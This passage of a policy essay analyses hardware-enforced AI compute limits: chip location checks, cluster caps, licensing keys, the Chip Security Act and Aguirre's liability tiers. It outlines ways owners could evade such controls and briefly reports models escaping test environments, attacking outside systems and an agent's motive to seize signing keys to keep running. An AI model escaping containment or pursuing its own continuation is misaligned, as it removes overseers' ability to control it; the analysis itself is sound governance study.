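*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. Aguirre's limit would hold up fairly well against a site of 10,000, at least at first, but a single container could reach MIRI's within a year. The difference narrows as algorithms improve. If Aguirre's limit were cut sixfold each year to keep pace, then after two years 10,000 hidden chips could reach it in 81 days.

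A hidden cluster could also continue training an existing model. Ten thousand H100s could add 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days to a model legally trained with 9.5 × 10²⁶, taking it over the limit. Enforcing flexHEGs could make this harder by releasing the weights of large models only in encrypted form, for use by other approved flexHEGs. They couldn't protect a model whose developer had already published the weights.

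## Limits on where chips are and how they connect

A regulator can also enforce a compute limit without counting the operations used to train a model. It can restrict how many chips exchange data fast enough to train one model, which limits the size of a cluster. Or it can check that chips are still where their owners say they are, which makes it harder to assemble a cluster in secret.

### Why training has needed fast links

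A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, enough to fill the memory of 25 H100s. Training needs several times that much memory, so developers split the model among many chips, which constantly pass partial results to one another.

A large run also trains many copies of the model at once. The chips process different text with each copy and calculate how its weights should change. They then average the changes and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

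Suppose a developer has two data centres with 50,000 H100s each, joined by a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If each update uses 30 million tokens, the chips compute for about 4.5 seconds. Sending two terabytes of proposed changes across the link then takes 160 seconds. The chips would be idle 97 per cent of the time, and a run that should take 289 days would take almost 29 years.

### Fixed sets and approved connections

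RAND's 2024 paper, which also proposed offline licensing, proposed a second mechanism that relies on this need for fast data exchange. In a "fixed set", as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, chips come in a sealed group called a pod. They exchange data at full speed inside the pod but have only a slow connection to anything outside. A company could serve customers from each of a hundred pods, but it would struggle to train one model across all of them.

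A slow connection would barely affect a chatbot, because text takes up little data. At one gigabit a second, a pod could send about 30 million tokens a second, far more than it could generate. At that speed, sending the proposed changes to the trillion-weight model would take almost four and a half hours. Regulators could therefore set the speed low enough to obstruct joint training without affecting most text services, though video services would need a faster connection.

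Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a sealed pod makes them hard to replace. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version with an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. The chips stop making new connections when they reach the cap, and only a regulator or another trusted body can raise it.

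The cap has to cover the whole group of connected chips. If it applied only to each chip's direct neighbours, a developer could connect thousands of chips in a ring, with each one connected to two others, which is a standard way to average the changes to a model. Aguirre's version avoids this problem with an allow list, which names the particular chips that may connect at high speed. A regulator could work out from its own list how large a cluster anyone could build, but it would have to update the list whenever a chip broke or an owner rearranged a data centre.

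Encryption could enforce either rule, as in the flexHEG design, because only approved partners would get the keys to read a chip's data. Nvidia's B200 servers already encrypt the links among their chips, but a regulator would also need control over the keys.

An owner might get around the restriction by sending data through a server's ordinary processor instead of the fast links between AI chips. This would slow training, and chip makers could make that route even slower. An owner could also break the protection on a few chips and use them as a bridge between pods, which would need to carry only the averaged changes to the model. An attacker has to unlock every chip to defeat offline licensing on 100,000 chips, but might need to compromise only a handful to join two large pods.

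### Training over slow links

Low-communication training weakens these limits without any tampering. In one common method, each data centre updates its own copy of the model hundreds of times before the copies are averaged.

If the two data centres above exchanged results after every 500 updates, they would compute for about 38 minutes and then communicate for 160 seconds, which would lengthen the run by only 7 per cent. At one gigabit a second, the run would take about eight times as long as it would without delays. Shortening the numbers from 16 bits to 4 before sending them would reduce that to less than three times. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them may produce a slightly worse model, and the developer might need extra computation to make up the difference.

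So far, models trained over the open internet are small by frontier standards. O'Gara and colleagues cite work by Prime Intellect, which trained the 10-billion-weight INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens across three continents in 2024. At six operations per weight per token, that training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, had 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the same calculation.

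That is half of MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a two-thousandth of Aguirre's, so a network limit looks far more useful for enforcing Aguirre's. MIRI's draft treaty would leave 16-chip clusters unmonitored, and 63 of them working together with little delay could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

A large company could probably do more than the internet projects suggest. O'Gara and colleagues report strong interest among AI developers in combining several data centres, and a large developer can pay for much faster links between them. At 10 terabits a second, the exchange in the example would take 1.6 seconds, so the developer could average after every update and lose about a quarter of its time. A limit on connections would have to cover these private lines too, but inspectors can look for them because they are physical cables.

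Spreading a training run over many sites is less effective against controls that apply to each chip separately. O'Gara and colleagues expect it to cause more problems for cluster limits and reports about training than for licences or location checks.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

The best-known way to check a chip's location uses the time a message takes to reach it and come back:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
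2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied. Since the number is new each time, the chip could not have prepared its answer in advance.
4. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

If a message takes *t* seconds to reach the chip and return, and light travels at *c*, the chip is at most *c* × *t* / 2 away. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay adds about 150 kilometres to the maximum distance.

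Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is no more than 600 kilometres from Singapore. The regulator can rule out Shenzhen, in southern China, because it is about 2,600 kilometres away and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away. It might still be in Johor on a congested network, but the regulator could no longer rule out Shenzhen.

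Readings from several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. A smuggler can easily delay a reply, but that only makes the possible area larger. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden country when they can't rule that out.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space, and they rarely take the shortest route. Regulators could estimate a chip's distance more precisely by allowing for these delays, but a smuggler with an unusually direct connection could then make the chip appear closer than it was. A limit based on the full speed of light is less precise but prevents this deception.

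GPS is more precise. But as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, its signals often can't get through data centre walls, and an attacker can fake them. The delay method works only if the chip's private key stays secret. A smuggler who copied the key onto another device could leave that device in Johor to respond to location checks in place of the missing chip. The method also needs a network connection, which some data centres avoid for security.

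An accuracy of a few hundred kilometres is enough to tell Malaysia from China. It is much less useful for a compute limit, because it can't distinguish two data centres in the same city, and a developer could move 10,000 chips from a declared site to a secret one nearby. A chip engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems keep checking that the others are still there. The checks don't show where a group is, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. Combined with a landmark, these checks could show inspectors that some chips had left a site even if they stayed in the country.

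Location checks would help most with the random inspections that Shavit proposed. A remote check could confirm that a registered chip was roughly in the right place, which would free inspectors to visit chips whose location was in doubt.

### What tracking would cost and find

The US government is interested in location checks because of smuggling. It has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025. If these chips performed as well as H100s and worked as one cluster, they could reach Aguirre's limit in about 64 days, but they are probably spread among many buyers.

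In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the most thorough assessment of location checks so far. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, concludes that location checks would help enforce export controls at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. But the paper also argues that they have significant shortcomings that the debate has neglected.

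They compared physical inspections, video inspections, chips sent in by mail, inventory software and several kinds of remote location. Their criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and the delay method, which CSET calls ping-based verification, met all four. The other methods fell short on security.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of inspections and pings with the number of diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings. This is good evidence that pings are at least as cost-effective as inspections under the range of assumptions CSET tried. It is weaker evidence about how much smuggling either method would stop, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved undetected. Feldgoise says that some smugglers might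 give up but that nobody can know how many.

CSET would use inspectors mainly to follow up suspicious pings. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that setting up a software-only scheme and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. CSET's wording suggests that governments should expect to pay more.

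Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a customer, so it is easy to lose track of who should know where they are. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for each chip's intended location, however many times the chip changes hands. To avoid conflicts of interest, an independent organisation certified by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would run the landmark servers. Companies could choose their own method at first, and after a trial period the bureau could require the best one.

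### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed with their own version, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original bill would have required exporters of high-performance AI chips already under export control to add "chip security mechanisms" to the chips and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

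The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. This version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism on every covered chip sent to, or moved within, a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

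A mechanism need not be part of the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and gives periodic on-site audits as an example. The Commerce Department would decide which measures to require. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that audits at predictable times would let an owner hide evidence before inspectors arrived, and that a year is too long to wait. The first objection seems right for any scheme that relied on audits alone. The department could address it by requiring surprise visits or pings.

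An earlier text also bars reading the law as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes this clause in reply to Nvidia's warnings about kill switches. Under that text, the department could require a mechanism that reveals that a smuggled chip has moved, but not one that disables the chip.

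### The industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argued that the original bill did not match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

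Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia was more positive in private. In November 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He added that the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests to confirm it.

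Nvidia's own software makes it more believable that a chip's location can be checked. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. When *MIT Technology Review* asked in October 2026 whether the tool could help prevent smuggling, Nvidia didn't answer directly and called known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

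A tool that works for a cooperative customer may still fail against a smuggler, who could disconnect the chip or interfere with the software. So the association could be right that nobody has tested tracking at scale against people trying to defeat it, even if Foster is right that Nvidia knows how to build it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips.

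### From committee to the defence bill

By July 2026 senators planned to add the Act and two other measures to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to a report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

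Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills in early December. On 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the three bills were in the House's final version of the defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Support had grown after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

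The Act is an export-control measure and sets no limit on training compute. A company with 200,000 H100s in Texas would not have to track any of them, because they never left the country. The same company could put 200,000 more in an approved data centre abroad and train a model there with twice the compute Aguirre's limit allows, while every chip correctly reported its location. The company would breach the Act only if some of those chips went to a forbidden destination.

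It could still produce parts that a compute limit would need, such as landmark servers and records of which chips belong where. Foster wants to go further with a 2027 bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. That would bring American law closer to RAND's offline licensing, but Congress would still have to write a limit on training compute separately.

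## Tampering, and who controls the permission to compute

A compute lock has to enforce a regulator's limit on a chip that the owner physically controls. Ordinary chip security protects the owner's data from outsiders, but with a compute limit the most likely attacker is the owner, who has plenty of time and perhaps a laboratory. The people who issue the licences also need oversight, since anyone who can refuse permission can shut down a rival's data centres.

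### Locks, seals and alarms

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish four kinds of protection:

- **Tamper-proof** measures make tampering impossible for every attacker who matters, given their skills and budget.
- **Tamper-resistant** measures make it too expensive for some of those attackers, but not all.
- **Tamper-evident** measures don't stop anyone, but they let an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has broken in, like the seal on a medicine bottle.
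- **Tamper-respondent** measures react to a break-in, for example by erasing the chip's secret keys.

AI chips are far from tamper-proof. Nvidia designed the H100's security features for cloud services, to stop customers from reading each other's data. According to Ansari, RAND found that these features do not protect the chip from physical attack. A sealed enclosure with an alarm would help, but it has to let out the heat from a chip that draws hundreds of watts, and the alarm must hardly ever go off by mistake. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 gave one false alarm in ten years, the operator would get about 27 a day.

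How strong the protection needs to be depends on who is attacking. Ansari divides attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | Realistic methods | What the hardware has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding a rule or a fee | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded group in a permissive country | The same, plus physical attacks on selected chips, such as inferring secrets from power use or disturbing the voltage during a check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
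| State | All of these, plus laboratories that can examine and edit circuits, and sabotage of the supply chain | Leave evidence that others can find |

Existing techniques can in principle prevent tampering by companies, provided chip makers apply them properly, but well-funded groups are harder to stop. Petrie's off-switch relies on thousands of tiny security blocks, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for the defences that bank cards and payment terminals use against physical attacks.

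For states, Ansari would settle for tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Tamper evidence works against a government that wants to cheat without getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues also consider "openly adversarial" attackers, who spend heavily and don't care who notices. A broken seal won't deter a government that has decided to abandon an agreement, and only warns other governments, which then have to respond another way.

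### One chip or all of them

Petrie designed the off-switch to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and assumed the main opponent would be a secret project with $1 billion to spend. If a laboratory could unlock one chip a day without damaging it, ten laboratories would need almost three years to unlock 10,000 H100s. Those chips would then need another eight years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit thousands of chips one at a time. Having to unlock chips individually gives less protection to MIRI's much lower limit, because 10,000 unlocked chips could reach it in three days.

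Some goals require far fewer chips than a large training run. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that a few compromised devices would be enough to fine-tune a model illegally, and that one might be enough to copy a powerful model's weights out of the protected system. The thief could then run the model on ordinary chips. The cost of attacking chips individually therefore protects a limit on large training runs much better than it protects encrypted weights.

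An attacker gains far more by compromising something that all the chips share, such as their design. A back door in the design would be present in every chip, and an inspector couldn't find it by comparing a chip with its blueprint, because the two would match. The worry has some precedent, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the security parts together and justify each choice to one another. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. The duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent, and both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

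A saboteur could also alter chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that independent testers examine one in every thousand finished devices, taking some apart to compare the circuits with the design. If someone has altered *n* devices, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 10 per cent for 100 altered devices, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99.99 per cent for 10,000. Sampling is good at catching sabotage on the scale a large training run would need, as long as the testers can recognise an altered chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that recognising one is getting harder as chips become more complex.

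Distributing the devices at random would give further protection. If 10,000 chips in a batch of a million had a back door, a customer who bought 50,000 would receive only about 500 of the compromised chips.

Someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips, and cutting the connection to the licensing office would stop them once their current licences expired. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and making licences last for days so that officials have time to restore the connection or deliver new licences on a storage device. But longer licences also delay a deliberate halt.

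A licensing office would have to expect attacks from AI systems as well as from people. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes 2026 incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. An AI agent trying to keep running would have an obvious reason to target the signing keys.

### Who should hold the keys

The chip maker could take on this role soonest, because it already signs the firmware. Aguirre would make the seller the default "governor" of large clusters. But the chip maker would be subject to its home government, and it could use the lock commercially. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip makers could use such functions to enforce their terms of service, for instance by preventing customers from building AI clusters out of gaming chips. A safety control could therefore also help a chip maker keep its prices up.

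A single government can enforce its decisions through courts and police, so it is the natural choice for regulating its own companies. But if it also controlled the permission to compute abroad, it could switch off another country's data centres. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown, and expects countries that import chips to resist it even if the technology works well. Other governments already complain of "AI protectionism" and American dominance.

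Several governments could share the power by each holding a key. If there are *n* holders and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief has to steal *k* keys, and any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block a licence by refusing to sign. With seven governments, the options include:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Governments needed to block a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
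| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures gives better protection against theft, but it also makes it easier for a few governments to coerce the others by withholding theirs. Aarne and Petrie suggest different numbers for different decisions. For an operating licence, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of them would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. A change to the rules in the firmware would need every approver's signature. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the existing one, so that no single state could shut down the whole system.

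Under this arrangement, operating licences would do little to enforce a compute limit between states, because a government that wanted its own developer to exceed the limit could sign the licence. The limit would have to be in the firmware rules. Those rules could be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver would accept, and AI developers might change their methods faster than the rules could be negotiated. Smaller countries could share one key as a bloc, but each would have little influence. Ansari notes that nobody has prototyped a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, or settled what should happen when one of them doesn't answer.

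An international agency could also hold the key. The IAEA, the usual model, inspects countries with their consent and cannot switch off a reactor, so an agency that could stop data centres would be far more powerful. If it held a single key, it would be as attractive to thieves as a government that held one. The agency could instead maintain the chip register and carry out inspections while the member states kept the keys.

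### Back doors and kill switches

In 2025, after the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that it did. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He pointed out that hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars use Nvidia's chips.

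Nvidia argues that mandatory controls inside the chip would create permanent security flaws and damage trust in American technology, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. The company prefers software that the customer controls. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a report that Nvidia's post seemed to be aimed at American lawmakers, whose Chip Security Act left room for remote kill switches later.

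Nvidia obviously wants to keep its foreign customers, but the security argument is serious, because a stolen signing key could affect every chip that relied on it. The argument is stronger against a secret remote command than against a licence with a published design and a known expiry date. The difference would matter less to a hospital, whose scanner would stop working either way. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, and would always allow some computing without permission. A small cluster with a slow outside connection could run anything, and programs the authorities had approved could run forever.

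This guaranteed minimum would also protect some university research, but it would do less for a new company trying to compete with the largest developers. Ansari warns that incumbents could influence the rules in their own favour, and that authoritarian governments could use the controls against their opponents. Splitting the keys among governments makes it harder for any one of them to abuse the system, but those governments might all favour large companies over newcomers.

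Open designs are the best answer to China's suspicion, because Beijing has little reason to accept Nvidia's word. Chinese engineers could study the security processor's blueprint, then take apart randomly chosen chips to check that the factory had followed it. If the security processor were separate from Nvidia's main processor, these inspections would reveal nothing about how the main processor works.

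Privacy is also a concern because companies don't want to reveal their methods and citizens may not want governments to know what they compute. Aarne and Petrie reply that their devices would prove only specific claims, and that the owner would always know what the device was proving and could refuse. That is much less intrusive than sending the government a full record of the chip's activity. But the owner has little choice if refusing means losing the right to compute.

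### Years to build, and chips already sold

CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and deployment another four years. A programme that started in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments lose their leverage over chip manufacture by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario, and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are rough, but they leave little time to spare.

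Algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after five and a half years, 16 H100s would need around three months to train a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. Progress may well slow before then, but a lock meant for today's largest clusters might arrive only when regulators needed to control very small ones.

Manufacturers are also still selling chips without these features. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on the makers' sales records, followed by inspections and, for some chips, a recall to add the new hardware. They expect good coverage because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. But if the census missed 1 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, and those chips were all H100s gathered in one place, they could reach Aguirre's limit in 143 days.

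Firmware updates could reach existing chips much sooner, and *Keep the Future Human* relies on them for the early stages, though Al Ramiah and colleagues rate their tamper resistance as low. Owners who expect an update to restrict their chips also have a strong reason not to install it, unless the law requires it or the manufacturer stops supporting chips without it.

Hardware limits on compute depend on having few chip makers to regulate. As of 2023, TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only companies making the most advanced processors. More firms now design AI chips, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, so regulators would have more versions of a lock to check. As long as these firms use the same few factories, governments can still require a lock on every chip those factories make.

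Independent Chinese production would be a bigger problem, and experts disagree about how close it is. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key manufacturing technology and another that its chips are approaching recent Western designs. Ansari also discusses a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own industry. A compulsory lock under American control could have a similar effect on other buyers.

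### Countries inside and outside an agreement

In Aguirre's plan, member states would write into law the compute limits they agreed with the new international agency. They would receive technical help with managing their AI systems, and would use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries that did not join.

Al Ramiah and colleagues call their version a "Compute Pause Button", because a national regulator or treaty body could halt large training runs by refusing to renew the chips' licences. Governments would also limit the number of AI chips that factories could produce, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets production quotas for controlled drugs. A country that broke the rules or stayed outside could lose access to advanced chips, chipmaking machines, design software and firmware updates. Poorer countries might get money and technical support to carry out inspections.

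The precedents are mixed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its 191 members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later built nuclear weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, governments can request surprise inspections of one another, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls without inspectors, and China is not a member. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that voluntary coordination could be a useful start but would not be enough by itself. Unlike nuclear material, chips also give off no radiation that inspectors could detect at a border.

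Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of holding members to an agreement. In the first, each country's chips prove that it is complying. A country that stopped providing proof would face retaliation, and the others might drop their own limits. In the second, the chips enforce the rules themselves, so a government couldn't abandon the agreement overnight. But a state that secretly found a flaw could remove the limits on its own chips while everyone else's stayed in place, and could then veto the repair. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on proof would probably be more stable.

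They also calculate that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in an AI race could be enough to keep two rival blocs in an agreement. A simplified version of the calculation values the current balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If the bloc that breaks the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, breaking it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, about the same as staying in, and any greater risk makes staying in the better choice. But if winning were worth 3, the risk would have to be above 55 per cent to make staying in the better choice. The agreement could therefore fail if either government valued victory very highly or thought the danger was exaggerated.

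China might also see little reason to join. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, argues that a country short of chips has to rely on better algorithms to catch up, so agreeing to limit AI-assisted research during the shortage would mean giving up its best chance of doing so. It criticises a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that combines tighter chip controls with a deal allowing both countries to pause development. LawAI would instead offer China equal access to chips in return for a joint slowdown, and would keep the controls as leverage until the two countries reached a deal. It compares the deal to the Cold War treaties that gave the United States and the Soviet Union roughly equal numbers of warheads.

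Under such a deal, the United States would give up its lead in computing power, which some Americans regard as a safeguard. Locked chips might make the deal easier to accept. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need for export controls, though they think governments would need extremely high confidence in it before lifting any. China would need similar confidence that the United States could not use the locks to stop Chinese data centres.

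## Autonomy, generality and capability as legal triggers

Even a perfectly enforced compute limit leaves every system below it legal. Aguirre deals with those systems through his liability rule and safety tiers, which depend on a system's autonomy, generality and capability. He calls the last of these "intelligence", which gives him the initials A-G-I. *Keep the Future Human* defines a strong form of each:

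| Property | A system is strong if it | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to | Self-driving cars, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Has a wide range of uses, performs tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
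| Capability | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. MuZero learned chess, Go and dozens of Atari games without anyone telling it the rules. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model from 2025.

Aguirre thinks the gravest risks come from systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and capability. According to Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, this combination makes people so effective, and machines that had it could replace them wholesale. If one property is missing, people have some way to stay in charge. A narrow system has little reach outside its field, someone has to act on a passive system's answers, and people can often catch a weak system's mistakes. This is a good argument about losing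 control of AI, but it is less convincing about harm in general, since a person can do terrible things with a tool that never acts alone.

### Tiers and safe harbours

Tiers RT-0 to RT-3 count how many of these strong properties a system has, and RT-4 covers anything above a compute limit. Only a system with all three faces strict liability, and its developer can return to fault-based liability if the system is:

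- small, meaning below a threshold of at most 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of inference
- weak, or roughly below human expert level at the tasks it is intended for
- narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that its developer designed and trained it for
- passive, or barely able to act or do complex multistep work without direct human involvement, even after modest modification
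- safe, either provably or because a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm.

These categories are not exact opposites of the strong forms. An assistant that handles a few dozen kinds of office work is too broad to be narrow, but it may not have strong generality either. "Weak" also depends on a system's intended purpose, while strong capability depends on what it does best, so a mediocre AI travel agent that can write expert-level malware would count as both weak and strong.

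### Five cases

| System | Strong properties | Tier | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Autonomy, and capability if it drives as well as an expert | RT-1 or RT-2 | Fault-based, because it is narrow |
| AlphaFold | Capability | RT-1 | Fault-based, because it is narrow and passive |
| Current chatbot without tools | Generality and capability, perhaps autonomy | RT-2 or RT-3 | Depends on how easily someone could make it act |
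| The same chatbot in a customer's agent framework | All three | RT-3 | Strict, unless it is small or proven safe |
| Current frontier agent | Probably all three | RT-3 | Strict, unless it is small or proven safe |

The tiers regulate a self-driving car more strictly when it drives better, which is strange because its main danger is bad driving. A car that drives worse than an expert is strong only in autonomy, so it belongs in RT-1. Once it drives as well as an expert, it moves to RT-2 and needs registration before training. MuZero, which plays games, is also in RT-2 in Aguirre's own examples. The liability rule handles the car better, because *Keep the Future Human* would leave it under existing regulation with no extra liability.

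The tier of a chatbot without tools depends largely on the model. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as an example of RT-1, since it is general but neither autonomous nor expert. A current model is strong in at least two of the three properties, and it may not count as passive if a customer can easily turn it into an agent.

RT-3 seems right for the frontier agent, though the classification is less certain than the table suggests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI stresses that it works under human direction, and a lawyer could argue that this rules out strong autonomy. But someone who sets a task and reads the result isn't overseeing the steps in between, and Aguirre's definition depends on what the system could do unsupervised.

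The safe harbour for small systems might still prevent strict liability from applying. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the highest threshold Aguirre allows, those models would qualify for the harbour unless a single system ran on more than about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's broader way of counting would put some of them above the threshold, but the rest could combine all three properties and still avoid strict liability without a safety case. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would be simpler to deny the harbour to any system that tests show is strong in all three.

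### Autonomy added after release

An agent framework is an ordinary program that runs a model in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account.
2. The model replies with the next action it would take.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

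A customer can turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop, without changing any weights. Auto-GPT, an early example, did this with GPT-4 in 2023, yet Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking autonomy. He presumably means that an autonomous system must be able to finish long tasks, which GPT-4 in a loop often couldn't do. With a better model, the same loop produces a capable agent.

Under the phrase "can easily be made to" in Aguirre's definition, a model that needs only a simple loop to act autonomously counts as autonomous from the day of release, even if its developer sells it as a chatbot. For a model with published weights, Aguirre would assume that users will remove any removable guardrail. The developer of a hosted model has a better case that the model is passive if the developer can detect and block customers who run it as an agent, but the developer would have to show that the blocking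 works.

If a travel company connects a model to a payment system and sells the result as a booking agent, the company is a provider under Aguirre's rule, and an injured customer could sue either it or the model's developer. A hobbyist who builds a similar agent for personal errands is harder to classify, because the hobbyist is both builder and end user, and the rule makes builders of autonomous systems liable but not end users.

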